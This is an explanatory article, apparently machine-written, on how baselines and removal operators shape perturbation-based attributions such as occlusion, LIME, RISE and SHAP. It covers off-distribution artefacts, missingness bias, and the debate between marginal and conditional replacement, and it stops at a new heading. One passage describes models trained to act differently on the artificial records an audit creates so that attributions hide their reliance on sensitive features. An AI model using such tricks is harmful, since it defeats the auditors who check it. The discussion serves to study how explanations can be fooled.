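# Off-distribution baselines and the faithfulness of perturbation-based input attributions

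## How removing part of an input gives an importance score

An attribution is a set of scores that record how much each feature of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features may be the regions of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. An attribution for an image is called a saliency map and usually appears as a coloured overlay. People want attributions mainly for models such as neural networks, whose calculations have too many steps to follow directly.

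Many methods score a feature by removing it, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that work this way. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they combine the measurements into one score per feature. Most models need a value for every feature, so a removed feature's value has to be replaced with another.

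### Masks, baselines and removal operators

Write $f$ for the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features. The output $f(x)$ is a single number, for example the probability that an image classifier assigns to the label "dog". The baseline $b$ is the value or content that takes the place of a removed feature, such as a zero, a grey pixel or a blank token. A mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 keeps the feature, 0 replaces it and anything between blends the two. The removal operator $R$ is the rule that takes an input and a mask and returns the altered input. In its most common form it is

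$$R(x, m) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. The simplest attribution sets the mask to 0 for feature $i$ and to 1 everywhere else. If $x_{-i}$ stands for the resulting input, the importance of feature $i$ is the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

The score is positive if the feature's actual value gives a higher output than the baseline does, and negative if it gives a lower one.

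The baseline need not be one fixed value. Many methods draw replacements from a dataset and average the model's output over the draws. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay, $x_S$ their values, $\bar S$ the set of features that go, and $X$ a random input from the data. Marginal replacement, which some authors call interventional, draws the baseline without regard to the features that remain:

$$f_{\text{marg}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

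Conditional replacement draws only from what is probable given the features that remain:

$$f_{\text{cond}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Suppose a loan applicant is 19 years old and the removed feature is length of employment. Marginal replacement may fill in thirty years, copied from another applicant, while conditional replacement would use only values that occur among 19-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree when the features are independent, which real features seldom are. Conditional replacement is much harder to compute because it requires an estimate of which values occur together.

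### Four common methods

Occlusion is the oldest of the four methods that recur in this literature. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph, when the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball was still visible. Their preprocessing subtracted the average training image from every input, so the network receives a mid-grey patch as values close to zero. Covert and colleagues accordingly list zero as occlusion's default baseline.

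*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches many features off at once. LIME draws many masks, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the mask, with more weight on masks that leave the input close to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution. For images, the features are patches of neighbouring pixels and the baseline is a colour the user chooses, often grey. For tables, LIME replaces each removed value with a random draw from a distribution that depends on the original value, so a category, for instance, always changes to a different one.

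RISE also uses random masks but fits no linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the importance of a pixel as the model's average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible,

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(R(x, M)) \mid M_i = 1\right],$$

and estimated it with 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They multiplied the image by the mask, which makes the baseline zero.

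SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right],$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so for large inputs practitioners estimate it by sampling, often with a version called KernelSHAP, which uses marginal replacement by default. Conditional replacement appears in the original description of SHAP as well, and two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

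All four methods try masks that somebody has fixed or drawn at random; other methods search for a good mask by gradient descent.

### A model with two features

The choice of baseline affects the result even for a linear model. Take the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input $x = (1, 3)$, which gives an output of 5. With a baseline of zero for both features, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2, to 3, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, to 2, so $x_2$ gets the higher importance score.

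Suppose that the average of $x_1$ in the data is 0 and the average of $x_2$ is 2.5, and use these averages as the baseline. Removing $x_1$ still lowers the output by 2. Removing $x_2$ changes it only from 3 to 2.5, which lowers the output by 0.5, so $x_1$ now has the higher score even though the model and the input are the same. The zero baseline compares the input with a case in which both features are zero, while the mean baseline compares it with a typical case. Since $x_2$ is large but close to its average, its score is much lower with the mean baseline.

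Default settings alone can produce this reversal. RISE with its zero baseline, applied to this model with each feature visible half of the time, gives scores of 3.5 and 4, ranking $x_2$ first. KernelSHAP averages over replacements from the data, which for a linear model is equivalent to inserting the means, so it gives 2 and 0.5, ranking $x_1$ first. The rankings disagree only because the baselines differ, though a user who compared them might conclude that one method is defective. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on the baseline correct, provided that the researcher states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one. That seems right in a case like this, where each method's scores are accurate for the baseline it uses.

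### Inputs unlike the training data

In the linear model above, one extra unit of $x_1$ adds 2 to the output however unusual the input is, so the example shows only baseline dependence. A neural network can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, which introduces a second effect.

The data distribution $p$ describes how likely different inputs are to occur in the model's training data. An off-distribution input has negligible probability under $p$. Training adjusts the model to give good outputs on inputs from $p$ but does little to constrain its outputs on other inputs. Removal operators routinely produce off-distribution inputs. For example, an operator might replace part of a photograph with a perfectly flat grey square, which very few photographs contain.

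A second small model from Sarpong and Commey illustrates the difficulty. Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, and suppose that the two features are always equal in the data. At the input $(1, 1)$, removing either feature with a zero baseline gives $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$, neither of which occurs in the data. The model $g(x) = x_1^2$ matches $f$ on every input that can occur, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Yet removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ in turn lowers the output by 1 and 1 for $f$, and by 1 and 0 for $g$. The scores of $x_2$ differ only because the models differ at $(1, 0)$, an input that will never arise in use.

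Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a general version of this point. If two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional replacement gives them the same attributions, while fixed baselines and marginal replacement may not. Whether the two models should get the same scores is debatable. Someone debugging $g$'s code would want to know that it ignores $x_2$, but someone interested only in its predictions on real cases might not care.

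An artefact here is a change in output caused by the model's reaction to an off-distribution input rather than by the loss of the removed feature's information. Zeiler and Fergus's pomeranian example looks like a loss of information, since the image does contain a tennis ball and the classifier predicted that label once the dog's face was covered. But a grey square also adds sharp edges and a patch of uniform colour, and we cannot tell from a drop in the output which of these changes caused it. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that masking pixels independently can cause large swings in the model's confidence, so they drew coarse masks of 7 by 7 cells and enlarged them smoothly to avoid sharp edges. Missingness bias is the systematic distortion of predictions and attributions by the way features are removed, for instance when grey patches push a classifier towards particular labels.

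### Faithfulness and its tests

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is different: it is agreement with what people would expect the model to use. Suppose that a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a case that Petsiuk and colleagues discuss. A saliency map that highlights the road is then faithful, but it scores badly against a hand-drawn box around the car. Because human annotations cannot settle whether an attribution is faithful, researchers have turned to manipulating the input and observing how the model responds.

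The deletion test removes features in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest score, and plots the model's output against the fraction removed. If the attribution has found the features that the model uses, the output should collapse early and the area under the curve should be small. The insertion test begins with an empty input and restores features in the same order; the output should rise early and the area should be large. Let $T_t$ be the top-scoring fraction $t$ of the features, and write $R(x, S)$ for the input that keeps the features in $S$ and replaces the rest. Then

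$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f\big(R(x, \overline{T_t})\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f\big(R(x, T_t)\big)\,dt.$$

In their experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to zero and used a heavily blurred copy of the image as the empty input. They reported the following averages for ResNet50, a standard classifier of everyday photographs.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
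|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

Two related measures use a single cut-off instead of a whole curve. Sarpong and Commey credit them to DeYoung and colleagues, who compiled a benchmark of text tasks. With $T$ as the set of top features,

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f\big(R(x, \overline{T})\big), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f\big(R(x, T)\big).$$

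Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the features an attribution ranks highest are removed, and a faithful attribution should make it large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low for a faithful attribution.

Every one of these formulas contains the removal operator, so the test needs a baseline too. In the two-feature model, under the zero baseline, deleting $x_2$ first lowers the output from 5 to 2, while deleting $x_1$ first lowers it only to 3. Under the mean baseline, deleting $x_2$ first lowers the output to 4.5 and deleting $x_1$ first lowers it to 3, so the opposite ranking scores better. RISE, the best of the three methods in the table, uses the same zero baseline as the deletion test that ranked it. A later section examines how far such results can support a claim of faithfulness.

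### Who relies on attributions

Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as an aid to trust, which people need before they act on a prediction or deploy a model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes several groups with different needs. A hospital may want to know whether a system that warns of cardiac arrest is ready for use in care. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan, so false positives are the more harmful error. If an attribution ranks a debt first only because the model reacts oddly to a blank in that field, the applicant may pay off the debt and still be refused. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can tolerate some false positives, since domain knowledge will weed them out, but has a bigger problem if the attribution misses a real effect.

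Regulators have an additional problem, because the party under audit may benefit from a particular result. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers modified models so that LIME and SHAP no longer revealed their reliance on sensitive features. This is possible because a model can behave differently on real and artificial inputs. A lender's model could base its decisions on a sensitive attribute for every real applicant but give harmless outputs on the patched-together records that the audit creates. The attribution would then describe only the harmless behaviour.

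## Why an unfamiliar replacement changes which features look important

A lender that wants to mislead an auditor has to train its model to treat artificial records differently from real ones. Ordinary models often do this even when no one intends it, and the attribution then includes the effect of that difference.

### Two causes of the same drop

Machine learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that removing features breaks this assumption. A fall in accuracy may therefore be due to the lost information or to the altered images being unlike those the classifier was trained on.

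The researchers tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. They then trained new networks of the same design from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, but the original network could not use it.

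The comparison suggests that roughly 13 points of the fall reflect lost information and the other 63 reflect the original network's failure to handle the altered images. The split is approximate because the retrained network is a different model and may rely on details that the original never used. Scattering grey pixels over a photograph is also harsher than covering one region of it.

A reaction to the replacement itself would do little harm to a ranking if it were equally strong for every feature, because it would raise all the scores by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect that. Suppose that the information lost by covering a dog's ear lowers the classifier's output by 0.10, and the information lost by covering a patch of plain wall lowers it by 0.02. The covering is a grey square, which stands out against the wall but blends into the fur. The classifier's reaction to the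 square lowers the output by a further 0.15 on the wall and 0.03 on the ear. The wall then scores 0.17 and the ear 0.13, so the saliency map highlights the wall.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several baselines and found that removing information conflicts with keeping the image looking normal. The baselines that removed information most efficiently also pushed images off-distribution faster.

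### How image classifiers react to missing patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined this reaction by comparing two ImageNet classifiers of similar size, a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and a ViT-S with 22 million. The ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers had to fill removed regions with something, and they used black. The ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a token that also encodes its position, and passes the tokens through layers that accept any number of tokens. To remove a patch, the researchers dropped its token without replacing it.

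"Missingness Bias in Model Debugging" describes an experiment that removed patches from 10,000 photographs in three different orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's label became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The ViT-S kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

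The same thing happened across the dataset. With a random half of each image blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which is hard to explain by lost information. The researchers also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how similar the new labels were to the old ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

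A developer debugging a model may want to know whether its recognition of objects depends on the people in the picture. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and compared the lists of other objects that each model detected before and after. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's lists more than dropping tokens changed the ViT-S's. A developer who tested only the ResNet could easily overestimate how much it depends on people to recognise other objects.

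Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet and a ViT-S with eight baseline colours, such as black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the top patches for two colours matched barely more often than those of two random attributions would. The ViT-S attributions were identical for every colour, but only because the masked patches' tokens were dropped and no colour was used, so this consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

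A second experiment does bear on accuracy. The researchers removed the patches that an attribution ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They tried four attributions on each model: its own, one from a model of the same design with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ViT-S, removing patches according to the model's own attribution changed the most predictions, followed by the attribution from the model with the other seed. The other two had little effect. On the ResNet, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. The test, like LIME, blacks out patches, and black patches change the ResNet's predictions wherever they fall. A ResNet user therefore could not have used this test to tell a good attribution from a random one, and the result does not prove that LIME's attributions for the ResNet were worthless.

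The main comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the ViT-S. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so the architecture explains part of the difference. Dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. Incomplete sets of patches are also absent from standard training, yet the ViT-S handled them well. An off-distribution input is therefore a reason to suspect a distorted output, but whether the distortion occurs depends on the model.

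The finding also held for a smaller ResNet and two other convolutional designs, and when average or random colours replaced black. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly recognise the blurred images.

It is less clear how deep the problem goes. Many proposed remedies retrain the network or alter its architecture, on the view that its internal processing breaks down on altered inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) challenge that view in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They left the network unchanged and fitted a simple linear correction to its outputs, which matched or beat the more demanding remedies on a range of medical benchmarks. If that holds more widely, a network that outputs "crossword puzzle" may still be extracting useful information from the visible patches and failing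 only when it converts that information into a label.

### Whether the reaction is an error

One can accept all of these results and still deny that the attribution is wrong. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this objection to Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features changed the prediction and so caused the drop. Asking what the model would have predicted if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

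A small experiment by Hooker and colleagues gives this objection some support. They generated data with 16 features, of which only the first four depended on the quantity that determined the label. All 16 also contained a shared disturbance, in different amounts. The researchers then took the worst possible ranking, with the other twelve features on top, and removed features in that order. A linear model fitted to the original data lost accuracy quickly, whereas retrained models lost none until all twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues concluded that a test without retraining can reward a completely wrong ranking. But a linear model fitted to all 16 features can use the twelve, even though they carry no information about the label by themselves. It can estimate the size of the disturbance from them and subtract it from the informative four. The fixed model relied on the twelve in this way,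 so removing them made the subtraction fail.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless think that off-distribution replacements are a mistake, for a different reason. They borrow Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that an explanation is "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. They suggest that readers expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. Where the training data do not constrain the output, it depends on other influences, such as the model's prior (the tendencies that come from the designer's choice of architecture and training settings) and the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

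Their illustration is a model that judges the sentiment of single words, trained on a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the attribution method replaces it with a mask token, the blank symbol that language models such as BERT use. Since each input is a single word, every removal produces the same input, and the score is always

$$\phi(\text{word}) = f(\text{word}) - f(\text{MASK}).$$

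The sentiment training examples contain no mask tokens, so the model never learned what $f(\text{MASK})$ should be. BERT's earlier training on general text does include mask tokens, but it teaches the model to predict the missing word, not to rate a blank as positive or negative.

Suppose that two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, agree on every word and give "fine" a 0.7 probability of being positive. One copy happens to give the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9. The importance of "fine" is then 0.2 in the first copy and −0.2 in the second, so the word counts as evidence for a positive rating in one and against it in the other. Both copies still rank the words in the same order of importance, because within each copy the same constant is subtracted from every score. In a longer text, each removal produces a different unfamiliar input, and the model's response to it can vary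 from word to word, so the ranking can change too.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed affects a neural network's outputs even for familiar inputs. Their claim that this influence grows off-distribution is mainly an inference from the lack of relevant training data. They have direct evidence, however, that the choice of replacement matters apart from the information removed. They deleted the same randomly chosen words from film reviews in several ways and measured the accuracy of a BERT classifier. Accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more when they set a word's internal representation to zero than when they inserted a mask token. Both methods removed the same words, so lost information cannot explain the gap. They propose adding inputs with removed words to the training data so the model can learn from them.

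### Two features that always agree

Much of this dispute fits into another pair of models whose two features are always equal. Let the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability one half, and compare

$$f_A = x_1, \qquad f_B = x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2).$$

On real inputs $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so both models output 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. Suppose we remove one feature at a time from $(1,1)$, using a zero baseline, and score each feature by the drop in output. Removing $x_1$ gives $(0,1)$, where $f_A$ outputs 0 and $f_B$ outputs −5. Removing $x_2$ gives $(1,0)$, where $f_A$ outputs 1 and $f_B$ outputs 6. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 for $f_A$, and 6 and −5 for $f_B$. According to the scores for $f_B$, $x_2$ strongly opposes the output.

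Conditional replacement treats the models alike. With no features known, the expected output is 0.5. Once either feature is known to be 1, the other must be 1 too, and the expected output is 1. Whichever feature comes first in the Shapley calculation therefore adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25.$$

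The table adds the Shapley values under marginal replacement, which for a linear model equal each feature's weight times its distance from the average.

| Method | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $f_A$ | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline, one feature removed at a time | 1, 0 | 6, −5 |
| Shapley values, marginal replacement | 0.5, 0 | 3, −2.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional replacement | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

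Training on the same data can produce either model. Suppose a developer fits a linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to these data by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Because the two features are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum of the weights to 1, as the data require, but leaves the difference between them at its random initial value. The weights are 1 and 0 in $f_A$, and 6 and −5 in $f_B$. Both pairs sum to 1, so which model the developer gets depends only on the random seed. If the developer adds a penalty on large squared weights, a common training setting, both weights move towards 0.5 instead. The seed and the penalty are the influences that Hase and colleagues had in mind, and here they almost entirely determine the marginal scores.

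The example also exposes a difficulty in the idea of an artefact. One way to separate lost information from the reaction to a strange input is to use conditional replacement as the standard. If $S$ contains every feature except $i$, then

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = \big[f(x) - f_{\text{cond}}(x_S)\big] + \big[f_{\text{cond}}(x_S) - f(x_{-i})\big].$$

The first bracket is the change from no longer knowing feature $i$, and the second is the rest of the drop. At $(1,1)$ the first bracket is zero for both features in both models, because each feature determines the other. Every drop therefore falls entirely in the second bracket, including the drop of 1 for $x_1$ in $f_A$, even though $x_1$ is the only feature $f_A$ uses. Calling that drop an artefact assumes that information in the data matters more than what the function does with its inputs.

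### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the conditional scores of $f_A$ wrong. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, they used the same example to show that conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the function does not depend on.

Their argument starts from a distinction between a property of a person and the number that somebody enters into the model. An applicant's true age is connected with length of employment, income and much else. Changing the number in the age field of the form changes none of the other fields. The inputs of the model are causes of its output in this narrow, technical sense, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them by intervention and let the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal theory, where "do" marks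 a value that someone sets rather than observes,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

and the right-hand side is marginal replacement. The creators of SHAP had treated it as a convenient approximation to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues think that the approximation was the right quantity all along, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" it.

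Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar view from the axioms that people cite in favour of Shapley values. One of these axioms, Dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature the model never uses. Marginal replacement satisfies it and conditional replacement does not. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional Shapley values still assigned non-zero scores to the other seven. If the developers had excluded one of those seven for fairness, an auditor might have accused them of using it.

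Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the simplest estimate of conditional scores can fail badly. It averages the model's output over the patients who share the known values exactly. If no two patients have exactly the same value for any measurement, then blood pressure alone identifies the patient, as does any other measurement. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and all the features end up with equal scores. Even a tiny amount of noise in the data can cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

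### The case for conditional replacement

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to marginal replacement. They call marginal Shapley values "off-manifold" because the combined records usually lie outside the region where real data occur. In their view, marginal replacement is an uncontrolled study of what the function does, because it runs a neural network on inputs where training did not constrain its behaviour.

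In an experiment on discrimination, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its direct dependence on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. Conditional replacement gave the two networks similar scores. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. If $x_1$ is sex and $x_2$ is a perfect proxy for it, a developer can replace the model $f = x_1$ with $f = x_2$, which reduces the marginal score of sex to zero without changing anyone's decision.

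Another experiment used artificial data so that the right answer was known. Each record had 20 features. In 99% of records, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed much less often. The marginal values failed because marginal replacement mixes records. Combining half of a record whose hidden value is 0 with half of one whose hidden value is 1 creates a new outlier, and the detector reacts to it. The marginal scores may still describe the detector's function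 correctly, but they would not help someone who wants to know what is odd about a particular record.

Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional scores come to reflect how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on survey data, using ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict the use of an eleventh drug. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and credited each question with the accuracy it added. The resulting scores were close to the conditional scores for the single original model. So the conditional score of $x_2$ in $f_A$ is correct as a statement about information, because anyone who knows $x_2$ can predict the output of $f_A$ perfectly.

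### Matching the replacement to the purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general. They call marginal replacement true to the model because it describes the trained function, and conditional replacement true to the data because it also reflects which features carry the same information.

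Their example of the first kind is a bank's model, since a refused applicant needs to know what would change its decision. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, on a large set of loans and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set the features to their average values one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. Their own analysis implies that this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. A linear model also responds predictably to unusual inputs, so the result may not hold for a neural network.

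For the second kind, Chen and colleagues used leukaemia research, where scientists look for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in real patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a group that rise and fall together and discard the others, even though one of those may be the real cause. Conditional values divide credit among the genes in such a group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal values. Changing the model can bring some of the same benefit. Marginal values recovered more of the 40 when the model was a form of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes.

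*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes much the same distinction, holding that conditional values suit the question of which features carry information about the prediction in the data as they occur. It also notes that two current packages for computing conditional importance do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees, so a scientist may have trouble judging whether a small difference in importance between two genes is real.

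An audit for discrimination may need both marginal and conditional scores. A marginal score for sex helps show whether the model uses that field, though someone can train the model to hide this. A conditional score shows whether the predictions carry information about sex, including through proxies, but not whether the model uses the field. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of the inputs to a model that predicts death within five years. The index still received a clearly non-zero conditional score because it correlates with waist size and other features the model did use. Including the index in the calculation also lowered the other features' scores. Anyone who reports conditional scores should therefore list every feature in the calculation, including those the model never received.

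For a developer who has to keep a system running, the marginal scores of $f_B$ are useful because they concern inputs that have not yet occurred. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from duplicate sensors, both reading 1, and the second sensor fails and reports 0. The output of $f_A$ stays at 1 while that of $f_B$ jumps to 6, a difference that conditional scores don't show.

Ease of understanding is a poor guide to choosing a replacement method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts assessed several kinds of Shapley value. The one they rated clearest draws each missing feature separately from its own distribution. This also breaks the links among the missing features, so it produces even more impossible records than ordinary marginal replacement.

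## Choosing what replaces a removed image region

Choosing a baseline is especially awkward for photographs because no pixel value means "missing". In a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, the background colour comes close. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, point out that ordinary photographs have no such colour, and that a grey pixel in a photograph represents the colour grey, not missing data.

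### A single colour

The simplest baseline replaces every removed pixel with the same colour, which may be black, the average colour of the training images, the average colour of the image itself, or a colour picked at random. This takes almost no computation and erases all detail inside the region, but it can't show the importance of features that already have the chosen colour. Painting a killer whale's black back black doesn't change the photograph, so the back scores zero however much the classifier relies on it.

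Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrated this blind spot for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If $x_i = b_i$, the first factor is zero and so is the score. They give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet it gets no importance if the baseline is also zero. One remedy they consider is to set each pixel's baseline to the value furthest from its own. No pixel then equals its baseline, but the baseline image looks like a harsh photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the original.

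Filling a removed region with a single colour also leaves the object's outline visible. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways, including with grey. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the original birds still gave the right class for 13.3% of the images with grey holes, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. It may have got some of these right from the background, since a bird's surroundings narrow down the species, but the bird's outline was also still visible.

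The outline of a removed region can carry information even when the pixels inside it do not. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-class task in which the object is on the left of the image in one class and on the right in the other. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the top-ranked pixels leaves a blank on the object's side. A classifier trained on such images can infer the class from the position of the blank.

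A grey region is further off-distribution in some photographs than in others. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out scattered parts of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Of 100,000 greyed-out LIME images they collected, the classifier put about a fifth into three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom.

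### Noise and shuffled pixels

Noise replaces each removed pixel with a random value. The values may come from a uniform distribution, in which every colour is equally likely, or from the colours of the image itself. *IBO* (2024), a study of microscope images of tissue, describes the second option as more realistic than black or blur, though it may still cause artefacts. Shuffling is similar, but it moves the removed pixels to random positions, either nearby or anywhere in the image, which preserves their exact colours but destroys their arrangement.

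Replacing a region with uniform noise avoids making any one colour systematically invisible to the attribution method. A random value can still match the original pixel by chance and wrongly give it a low score, so Sturmfels and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many draws. Some methods add noise to the original values instead of replacing them. If the noise is weak, the model can still read the original, and all the attribution scores are too low.

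Noise left the fewest birds recognisable (4.4%) of the four fills that Agarwal and Nguyen compared, but it may not have removed the most information. Real photographs seldom contain a bird-shaped area of static, and the static may have kept the classifier from using clues that remained in the background. A recognition rate cannot separate this disruption from the loss of information.

### Blur and local averages

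Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which nearer pixels count for more. A blurred region looks less strange than a grey square because out-of-focus areas are common in photographs. But blurring removes only fine detail and keeps broad shapes and colours. The classifier still recognised 26.4% of the blurred birds, twice as many as with grey. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, its average confidence in the right class was still 0.32.

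Blurring biases the attribution towards features with fine detail. It barely changes a pixel in a cloudless sky, because the neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, but it greatly changes a pixel on the edge of a feather. If a classifier relies equally on the blue of the sky and the pattern of the feathers, the attribution will mostly show the feathers.

One can instead fill the removed region with an average of only the remaining pixels, so that its original content doesn't affect the replacement. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) tried this with a 15-by-15-pixel window in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Rong and colleagues use a related method, noisy linear imputation, which interpolates from neighbouring pixels and adds noise to make the outline of the hole harder to detect. Both methods take little compute, but they give low scores to regions that match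 their surroundings, and they fill large holes in textured areas with visibly smooth patches.

### Sampling from a Gaussian model

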